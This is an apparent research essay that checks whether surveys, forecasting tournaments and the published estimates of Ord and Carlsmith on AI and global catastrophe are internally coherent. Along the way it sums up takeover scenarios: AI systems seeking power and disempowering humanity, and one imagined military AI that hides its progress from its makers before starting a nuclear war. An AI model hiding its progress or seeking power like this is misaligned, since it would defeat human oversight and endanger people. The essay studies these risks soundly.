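The top level of the severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and any one of them is enough, which makes an 85% chance of catastrophe more plausible than it sounds. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would losses of $100 billion, several countries without power, or a global loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. One expert on AI discrimination thought it would be hard to keep the cost below $20 billion a year even with mitigations,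 which comes to $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths have produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The answer format may have raised the figures too. With five severity levels, partition dependence would pull answers towards 20%.

### Are the 24 risks separate?

Saeri and colleagues write in a supplement that the list of risks was designed to be mutually exclusive and to cover everything, so that experts would rate clearly distinct things. But in a footnote to the main text, they write that the list's compilers did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive.

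The list comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, putting each one in the most relevant category. Each written description therefore belongs to only one category, but a single disaster can still involve several. The definitions even refer to each other. By definition, dangerous capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people or misaligned AI systems, which are both listed separately.

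Some of the 24 are also different stages of the same catastrophe. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of existential hazards in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They point out that most studies treat threats as distinct, whereas a global catastrophe tends to combine a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to take adequate precautions. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a model without proper testing, no regulator steps in, and criminals use the model to shut down power grids in several countries. That one event could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

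The 24 probabilities sum to about 250%, using the exact figures for the top five risks and the minimum for the others. If we treat the panel as a single person, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5%, the largest single figure, to 100%. If it were 100%, a catastrophe would involve two or three of the listed risks on average. If it were 50%, the average would be five, which seems possible given how much the categories overlap. If it were 21.5%, the average would be nearly twelve, which is hard to believe. Under this broad definition of catastrophe, the panel's figures therefore suggest a total nearer the upper half of the range than the bottom.

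Treating the panel as one person is a big simplification, however, because experts skipped the risks outside their expertise. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and on average an expert rated about eight of the 24 risks. Nobody had to check whether all 24 probabilities made sense together. The later rounds didn't change this, since they showed experts how others had answered the same question, but not how their own answers to different questions compared.

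Every respondent picked the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity, which specialists in that risk rated. For this risk at least, the specialists don't appear to have been more alarmed than the other respondents. But concern and severity are different things, and Saeri and colleagues still list heightened concern among specialists as a possible source of bias.

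### A list that came with a total

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the earliest of these surveys and in one respect the most useful, because it asked about both individual risks and the total. Participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 gave their best guesses of the probability of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, and of the overall risk of human extinction by then. AI was one of the eight, so the total covers extinction from any cause.

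| Risk | Median probability of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |
| Sum of the eight | 17.6% |
| Overall risk | 19% |

The individual risks add up to slightly less than the total. Nuclear wars are also wars, so the sum counts them twice. Without the separate estimate for nuclear war, it falls to 16.6%. If the remaining seven risks were independent, their combined probability would be 15.6%. These figures leave between 2 and 3.5 percentage points of the total for risks not on the list, which was openly incomplete. Participants suggested adding totalitarian world government, climate disasters and asteroid impacts, among others.

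The medians also follow the subset rule wherever one can check it. Nuclear war never gets a higher figure than war in general, and for each disaster the probability of a billion deaths is no higher than that of a million, and extinction no higher than a billion. (For AI the last two are equal, at 5%, as though any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, extinction is a hundred times less likely than a billion deaths.)

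Sandberg and Bostrom warn that "unpacking bias" may have affected the results. People tend to judge an event more probable when a general description of it is replaced with a list of specific ways it could happen. The sum of the estimates for single routes shows no sign of this bias here, though the bias could have raised both those estimates and the total.

This is weak evidence that each person's estimates are consistent, because all the figures are medians from an informal survey. Some participants may have given probabilities for single risks that summed to far more than their total, even if the medians did not. Sandberg and Bostrom plot everyone's answers, but in a separate chart for each risk, so a reader can't match one person's answers across questions. They also left out non-responses, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the figures for individual risks are too high, and the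 probability left for unlisted risks is larger than it appears from the medians.

### Shares of a catastrophe

Another way to handle several routes is to ask people to suppose that the catastrophe has happened, and then to say how. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did this in August 2020 with researchers who worked on AI safety or governance. They approached 135 people and 75 responded. An existential catastrophe, for this purpose, meant extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Respondents gave a probability for each of five scenarios, and one for "other":

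- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly takes over the world.
- Many AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking take over once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war that would not otherwise have been catastrophic.
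- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

Clarke and colleagues tried to define the scenarios so that they wouldn't overlap. Misuse during a war brought about by AI counts as war, and the third scenario excludes cases where either of the first two also occurs. The war scenario requires deliberate human actions as the immediate cause, so a nuclear war that started with an out-of-control AI air-defence system would count only if people chose to launch. These rules make the answers close to crude probabilities divided by the probability of any AI catastrophe. Some overlap remains, as Clarke acknowledged in a 2023 comment.

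The mean answers were between 15% and 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other", so they sum to between 100% and 115%. The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other", so they sum to between 70% and 82.5%.

Clarke and colleagues published only a short version of their results, which does not report whether the form required each person's six answers to total 100%, how many people's answers did not, or how those answers were handled. A newsletter summary posted under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes respondents as allocating probabilities across the options, which suggests the answers were meant to total 100%. But Clarke and colleagues also told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so anyone who followed that instruction could have left some of the six answers blank.

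Skipped answers could push the sum of the means above 100% without anybody making a mistake. The mean for the war scenario, for example, includes only the people who answered that question, who have thought about war and perhaps take it more seriously. An excess of up to 15 points is therefore not good evidence of incoherence.

The results include a rare published comparison between a sum of medians and a median of sums. The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with the wrong goals gaining influence over the future. Their medians sum to between 30% and 37.5%, but when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's own answers for the three, the median total was 50%. Adding the separate medians therefore underestimates the weight these researchers gave to such scenarios by at least 12 points. The three means sum to between 45% and 54%, which is much closer to 50%.

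Disagreement among respondents explains the difference. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Many respondents thought one scenario was the most likely, but they chose different ones, so the median for each scenario was low.

Changes in conditional answers over time also need careful interpretation. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now gave the first scenario, the sudden takeover by one system, a lower probability than when they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may now expect something else to happen first, which lowers a scenario's share just as it lowers a crude probability.

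Respondents were also not entirely clear on what counted as a catastrophe "due to AI". The definition covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if anyone had built it. Clarke and colleagues confirmed that they meant to include such cases and regretted not making this clear. In a comment under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one respondent recalled not knowing whether to count them.

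### Two totals in one survey

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, sent a survey with two main questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four responded. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", each for a different reason.

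| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

Bensinger asked both questions in case the answers turned out very different. Someone might think that AI systems with unintended goals would remain a grave danger even after an enormous amount of research. That person should give a lower answer to the first question than to the second, because more research would not have prevented the harm.

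Neither event contains the other, so the 10-point gap is not a framing effect and doesn't break the subset rule. Respondents disagreed about which event was more likely, and some explained their answers in comments. One gave 10% and 12%, because the people building advanced AI might ignore what the research recommends. Another gave 26% and 66%, partly because alignment might be impossible to solve. A third gave 10% and 5%, because a massive research effort might also prevent disasters caused by failures of coordination, including nuclear war.

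Some comments show how much the answers depend on how respondents read the question. One respondent answered 50% to the second question, but added that the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. The broad reading also counted futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI and humanity misses out on what it could have achieved. The gap between this respondent's two figures is larger than most of the differences between surveys.

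The comparison with the survey by Clarke and colleagues is more troubling. They also asked for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including from deliberate misuse and war, and the median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. Bensinger's second question was only about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, yet the answers were much higher, with a median of 30% and a mean of 40%, which Bensinger found striking.

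The two surveys had partly different respondents, which explains much of the difference in their results. Among people who named their employer, 19% worked at MIRI in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the other. The MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% on Bensinger's second question. Without them and the people who named no employer, the mean falls to 28%, fairly close to the other survey's 23%, but the median is still 26%, against 10% in the other survey. Only 22 people remain after these exclusions, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

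The surveys also differed in wording and format. "Drastically less than it could have been" may sound more likely than "existential catastrophe". Bensinger noted that respondents to the other survey chose from a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem more normal, whereas he let people enter any number. He also thought his public arguments that the risk was high might have influenced some of his own respondents. As with the loss-of-control question in ESPAI, the narrower danger received the higher figure, but these two surveys differ in too many other ways to treat that as an error of judgement.

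### What leaders in the field included in a total

A February 2026 survey of people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, has the same problem of interpretation. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The respondents chose to work on such risks, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

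The question doesn't name AI or any other cause, so respondents didn't have to say which cause was responsible, and their comments suggest that they would have disagreed. One thought that outright extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and that most of the probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another described a direct path: competition between companies and countries produces a superintelligence that nobody can control. If the organisers had asked how much of the total was due to AI, the first person could have answered "most of it" or "very little", depending on how far back they traced the causes.

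They disagreed even more about the outcome. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. So two people could expect the same future and give very different totals. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more resources for preventing a group of humans from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. It isn't obvious whether life under such a state counts as "human disempowerment", since some humans would have all the power.

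### What each design can test

The Delphi study lists 24 risks but gives no total, so it cannot show that anyone's routes sum to more than their total. It could show a breach of the subset rule if one risk were wholly contained in another, but none of the 24 clearly is.

A survey can instead ask people to assume that a catastrophe happens and divide the probability among the routes. If the shares must total 100%, people have to resolve any inconsistency before they answer, so researchers never see it. But multiplying each person's shares by their separate estimate of the total risk gives route probabilities that add up to that total. Researchers have to do this multiplication before averaging. If the people with the highest totals mostly expect a takeover by AI systems, multiplying the average total by the average share for war would overstate the danger from war.

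Asking for the total risk in two ways is a good test of whether wording affects the answers, provided that both questions describe the same event or one event includes the other. Bensinger's pair of questions doesn't meet that condition, and wasn't meant to. The ESPAI pair does, but different people answered each question.

The 2008 survey is the only one of these that had people estimate several routes and the total separately, and its medians are consistent with each other. To test properly whether such estimates add up, researchers would have to ask the same people for the probability of every route and of the total, tell them how to count a catastrophe with more than one cause, vary the order of the questions, and publish each person's answers.

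## Forecasting tournaments and panels: AI risk against risk from all causes

The XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, comes closer to that test than any of the surveys. The organisers asked the same people about several causes of catastrophe and, separately, about catastrophe from any cause, and they released the individual answers. The total here is the risk from all causes, and AI as a whole is one part of it, alongside nuclear weapons and pathogens.

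### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and people who study existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to 80,000 Hours. Participants first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their answers at every stage.

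The main questions covered catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and extinction, defined as a fall in the world population to below 5,000.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the participants, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that good written arguments could also win prizes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that both sides held about the same views after four months of discussion as they had at the start.

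Reciprocal scoring judges each question separately, so it doesn't reward people for giving answers that are consistent with each other. If the group's medians didn't add up, someone who predicted them perfectly would also give answers that didn't add up.

### Parts and totals in the XPT

The table gives the median probabilities by 2100. The AI figures and the superforecasters' totals come from Hadshar, and the nuclear figures from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute. The pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the experts' totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. "Other natural causes" includes asteroids and volcanoes.

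| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | – | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the parts | 23.9% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 0.47% |
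| Any cause | 20% | 9.05% | 6% | 1% |

The parts sum to more than the total only in the column of experts' figures for catastrophe. The missing entry in that column would hardly change the sum, because the superforecasters gave it 0.05% and the two groups nearly agreed about natural causes of extinction. In the other three columns, the parts sum to less than the total.

Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions gives little reason to trust one group more than the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

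### Why the experts' parts exceed their total

In the experts' column, the 12% comes from thirty AI specialists, the 8% from thirteen nuclear specialists, and the two pathogen figures from seven biorisk specialists. The 20% total comes from all the experts together, as Karger explained to 80,000 Hours. If specialists worry more than their colleagues about their own subject, the figures for separate risks will add up to too much, even if each person's own estimates are consistent.

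Removing the excess this way would require a median for AI of about 8% among all the experts. That seems possible, because even the AI specialists disagreed a good deal, and the five who best predicted other people's answers had a median of 3%. For nuclear weapons, the choice of panel makes little difference. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the same 8% for 45 experts in other fields, and 7.24% for 15 general experts on existential risk.

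Overlap could also account for the excess, because a catastrophe from one cause doesn't rule out a later one from another. If the four causes in the column were independent, the total would be 22.1%. A little dependence between them would lower it to 20%. If unlisted causes added nothing to the total, an average of 1.2 listed causes per catastrophe would be enough to explain the excess.

Participants did have such combinations in mind. Hadshar collected arguments from the teams in which AI systems kill with pathogens or nuclear weapons. One team imagined a military computer virus that learns to hide its progress from its makers and then launches a nuclear war on its own. The AI question was about how likely it was that AI "will cause" the outcome, and the nuclear question was about "incidents involving nuclear weapons", so on a plain reading the virus scenario counts under both. Karger said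 the definitions ran to about three pages each, and their details may have settled some of these cases.

So the experts' 4-point excess is weak evidence of bad judgement. Either the mixture of panels or a moderate overlap could produce it, and both probably contributed.

### Why the other parts fall short

The obvious explanation for a shortfall is that the list leaves out some causes, such as climate change, famine, conventional war and dangers nobody has thought of. For catastrophe, the superforecasters' estimates for the listed causes together come to only about 1 percentage point less than their total of 9.05%, and the omitted causes could easily account for the difference.

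Their extinction figures are harder to explain, because the risks from individual causes add up to less than half of the total. The gap is proportionally even larger for earlier dates. The next table compares the superforecasters' total with the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes. It omits pathogens because the published forecasts for them cover only 2100.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
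|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, sum of three causes | 0.51% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction, sum of three causes | 0.0015% | 0.041% | 0.46% |
| Extinction, any cause | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The total for extinction by 2050 is about seven times the sum. Pathogens can't account for the difference of 0.26 percentage points, since the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from them at only about 0.012% for the whole period to 2100. Taken at face value, these medians mean that more than four-fifths of the risk of extinction before 2050 comes from something the tournament had no separate question about, and it is hard to think what that could be.

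The main tournament left out pathogens because the institute and its funders worried that discussing them would generate dangerous information. Participants answered questions about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without writing arguments. Williams reports that both groups' medians for extinction from natural pathogens fell by an order of magnitude between the two surveys, as did the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens. Estimates this small evidently change easily, but even ten times the superforecasters' final figure for pathogens would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the sum for 2100.

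Chance is a weak explanation for the gap between the superforecasters' total and the sum of their parts, though it might explain the experts' gap. According to a comment under the announcement of the results, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median total extinction risk has an upper end only twice its lower end. If such an interval contains their total of 1%, it can't reach below 0.5%, so it excludes the 0.47% that their parts sum to. The sum also has sampling error, so this doesn't rule out chance. For the specialists and the other experts, the upper end is three times the lower, so the interval could contain both 4.6% and 6%.

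### Medians against means

The remaining possible explanation is the use of medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reanalyzes the individual answers, allows a comparison of medians with means. It pools experts and superforecasters, leaves out answers of exactly zero, and converts each answer into the constant yearly risk that would produce it by 2100. Yearly risks from independent dangers add up almost exactly, so the conversion removes the effect of overlap between them from the comparison.

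| | Median, by 2100 | Mean, per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.0% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.021% |
| Other natural causes | 0.005% | 0.008% |
| Sum of the three | 1.1% | 0.149% |
| Any cause | 2.2% | 0.165% |

The medians in the table are the yearly figures converted back to totals for the period. The medians for the listed causes add up to half of the median total, while the means add up to 90% of the mean total. Pathogens and other unlisted causes could plausibly account for the remaining 10% of the mean total.

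The means don't establish that the shortfall is just an effect of taking medians, because they mostly reflect the most worried participants. For instance, the highest answer for natural causes was a yearly risk equivalent to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, and that answer alone makes up about 70% of the mean for natural causes. The means are good evidence that the pessimists' answers roughly add up, but a typical participant may still have left half of their total to causes that the tournament didn't list.

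Another reason for doubt is that people in the XPT who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens too. Medians fail to add up mainly when people disagree about which danger is greatest, so this correlation should make the problem smaller. It isn't perfect, though, so medians can still be misleading.

AI's apparent share of the total risk also depends on which average is used. For the same set of answers, AI accounts for 45% of the total if one divides the medians and 73% if one divides the means. With geometric means it is 40%, which *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calls somewhat intriguing.

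### Did individual participants contradict themselves?

The pooled answers are consistent with the subset rule wherever it can be checked in the reanalysis. The estimate for extinction from any cause is higher than the estimate for each single cause at the 5th percentile, the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum. Five people gave extinction from any cause a probability of exactly zero, while seven did so for AI, nine for natural causes and ten for nuclear weapons. The count for any cause should be the lowest, because anyone who rules out extinction altogether must also rule out each cause.

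This doesn't guarantee that each person was consistent, because the reanalysis summarises one question at a time. The lowest nonzero answer for extinction from any cause was about one in 100 billion, while the lowest nonzero answer for natural causes was 150 times as high. Whoever gave the one-in-100-billion answer must have put natural causes at exactly zero, skipped that question, or rated extinction from natural causes as more likely than extinction from any cause.

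Anyone with the data could count how many participants gave AI a higher probability than all causes together. Neither the reanalysis nor the institute's posts on the results include that count or mention any warning to participants about inconsistent answers. Hadshar notes only that the institute asked for the total "independently", instead of calculating it from the single causes. At least some impossible answers reached the team discussions. One participant later recalled colleagues who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050.

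Williams raises the possibility that forecasters didn't connect their overall figures with their figures for particular pathways. The biorisk specialists' median probability of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity was 10.25%, against 4% for the superforecasters. Yet the specialists expected fewer laboratory leaks, one way this could happen. Their median for the expected number of leaks killing more than 1,000 people by 2050 was 0.5, against the superforecasters' 0.68. For bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, the specialists' median was zero, both for states and for other attackers.

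Those answers could still be coherent. The attacks might come after 2050, or the specialists might have had another route in mind. Williams suggests one in which an AI system deliberately releases a pathogen. That route could be counted under AI, under pathogens or under both, which raises the same counting problem again. Only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey, and some of the pathway questions were optional, so the medians may also come from different groups of specialists.

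### A conditional question with two meanings

After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, has arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction caused by AI. On this comparison, the assumption more than quadruples the superforecasters' median, from 0.225% to 1%, and triples the AI specialists', from 2% to 6%.

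However, the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, doesn't mention AI as the cause. Read literally, it asks about extinction from any cause in a world with AGI, so the answers should be compared with the earlier totals for all causes. Those totals were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the answers that assume AGI. On this comparison, the arrival of AGI adds nothing to the risk of extinction, which is very hard to reconcile with the same groups ranking AI as the most likely cause of it.

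The match may be a coincidence. Not everybody answered the follow-up survey, the experts' total comes from all the experts and not just the AI specialists, and people tend to give round numbers such as 1% for small probabilities. Given the context, most people probably took the question to be about extinction *by* AI. But without that phrase, the question could also mean extinction from any cause, and on that reading the fourfold increase disappears. The published medians can't show how each person read it.

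### LEAP: the same comparison, person by person

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar pair of questions and analysed the answers in a better way. It asked them in the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The wave ran from 19 May to 10 June, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The questions used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe.

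Respondents gave forecasts for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% given slow progress and 10% given rapid progress. The median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15% given rapid progress.

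These medians obey the subset rule. The institute also divided each respondent's probability for AI by their probability for any cause. Among experts, the median share for AI was 67% given rapid progress and roughly 30% given slow progress.

Dividing 10% by 15% also gives 67%, but the two results didn't have to match. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts. The person with the median answer for AI may therefore be far from the median on the total. Three invented respondents with the same medians as the panel show how the two results can differ.

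| | AI | Any cause | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Second person | 10% | 8% | 125% |
| Third person | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 80% |

The ratio of the medians is 67%, but the median share is 80%. More importantly, only the last column shows that the second person's estimates contradict each other. A share can't coherently be above 100%, because a catastrophe from AI is also a catastrophe from some cause. Counting the shares above 100% would directly test the subset rule and avoid the problems with medians and mixed panels.

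The institute's post gives the median share but not that count. A median of 67% means that at least half of the experts gave shares of 67% or less, but it doesn't show what the rest gave. The slow scenario is slightly more informative, since at least half gave shares of about 30% or less, well below the limit.

### Does the rest of the risk stay the same?

The post doesn't give a total for the slow scenario, but if 2% is about 30% of it, the total is about 7%.

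| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Any cause | about 7% (implied) | 15% |
| Difference | about 5% (implied) | 5% |

Subtracting AI risk therefore leaves about 5% in both scenarios. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that the median share is close to the ratio of the medians in the slow scenario too. If the share in that scenario were 25% instead of 30%, the remaining risk would be 6%, and if it were 35%, the remaining risk would be just under 4%.

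The estimates could be coherent even if the difference changed. Rapid progress could bring better vaccines and make pandemics less deadly, or it could unsettle nuclear deterrence and make war more likely. But the result is some evidence that the experts didn't reach the 10% simply by relabelling existing dangers. If people who imagine rapid progress just started calling a future nuclear war an AI catastrophe, the figure for AI should rise and the total should stay the same. Here the total rises by about 8 points, as much as the figure for AI, so the experts as a group seem to regard most of the AI risk in the rapid scenario as additional risk.

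Both columns depend on a scenario, so turning them into one overall forecast would require a probability for each scenario. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, which isn't quite the probability of that scenario. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the report had presented this figure as an ordinary probability, and the institute changed the wording.

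### A smaller disaster

The ninth wave also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. For experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031.

In comparison, experts in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks gave a 21.5% probability to a catastrophic outcome from "dangerous capabilities" alone over roughly the same period. One might expect the LEAP event to have a higher probability, because it has the same financial threshold and a far lower death threshold, and it covers AI of every kind.

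The definitions differ enough to explain the reversal. The Delphi study counted harm that built up over five years and included other kinds of harm, such as a global loss of privacy, while LEAP's question covered a single event. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while the LEAP figure is only approximate because it comes from multiplying two medians. Even if both numbers are taken at face value, it is hard to tell whether experts expect a large AI disaster by the early 2030s.

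### Can there still be a catastrophe without AI?

In their written explanations, the LEAP experts disagreed about what the AI share means. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave low shares rejected this argument and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

Part of that is a disagreement about whether armies, laboratories and power grids will run on AI by the time disaster strikes. Another part is about how to count. Suppose a nuclear war begins in 2070 over a disputed border, after AI systems have helped both governments read each other's intentions and choose targets. This is an AI catastrophe on the "contributes at all" reading, but probably a nuclear one on the credited-cause reading, which would treat AI as part of the setting, like radar or telephones.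 Two experts who agree on every detail of that war, and on how likely it is, could therefore give quite different shares.

The Forecasting Research Institute's post allows both readings, since it refers to a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and an "AI-related" one in another. The border war fits "AI-related" much better than "directly caused by AI".

If every respondent had used the broadest reading and accepted that AI will be everywhere, the share in the rapid scenario would be close to 100%. The median of 67% suggests that many did not. The remaining 5% is also ambiguous. It is the chance of a catastrophe in which AI plays no part if a respondent counts any involvement of AI, but if the respondent counts only direct causes, it also includes wars and pandemics that AI made worse, some of which might never have happened without it.

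## Published estimates built from parts: Ord and Carlsmith

When one person estimates every part and the total, a mismatch between them can't come from group medians or mixed panels. Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith have each published an estimate like this, showing all the parts. Ord lists separate sources of catastrophe, whose probabilities can be added to approximate the total, while Carlsmith breaks a single route into successive steps, whose probabilities are multiplied.

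### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the chance that each of eleven sources will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. His definition includes extinction, as well as a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers.

| Source | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
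| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Sum of the eleven | | 19.0% |
| Combined as independent risks | | 17.8% |
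| Ord's stated total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Unusually, this list is complete, because it includes an entry for unforeseen dangers. The total must therefore lie between the largest entry (10%) and the sum of all the entries (19%), and it does.

Treating the risks as independent removes about half of the 2.3-point excess, and rounding could easily account for the rest. The total is then 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6, whereas the plain sum would round to 1 in 5.

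Ord notes under the table that the numbers don't quite add up, both because making them do so would suggest a precision they don't have and because risks don't combine by simple addition. He expects most pairs of risks to be somewhat positively correlated, which would bring the total a little below 17.8%. He also warns that each entry could easily be three times too high or too low. The AI entry alone could then be anything from 3% to 30%, so a 2-point discrepancy in the total hardly matters.

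The scope of the AI entry is less clear. Ord mostly discusses an AI system seizing control of the future, but he also mentions a slow slide into a world run by AI, and deliberate misuse. The table has no separate lines for these two routes. They might be part of the 10%, or of the 2% for other human-made risks, or Ord might have considered them too small to list. If they aren't in the 10%, his total for catastrophe from AI by any route is higher than the figure people usually quote.

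The table's consistency doesn't make it accurate. *A Critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics for combining risks, but objects that the inputs rest on intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion. The four writers who examined the relevant chapter disagreed about whether numbers this uncertain are better than none. James Fodor, replying to Ord in 2020, put the risk from unaligned AI over the same period at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Aird (2020), who recorded both figures in a database of such estimates, notes that Fodor considered only one pathway, leaving out misuse, for example. That narrower scope may explain some of the difference, though surely not most of it.

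### Six steps to one catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines one route in much more detail. On this route, people lose control of AI systems that seek power, and these systems permanently disempower humanity before 2070. Carlsmith wrote the report for his employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. He gives each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

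| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
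| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication doesn't require the premises to be independent. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, so the product is the probability that all six are true, provided the person has estimated each probability correctly.

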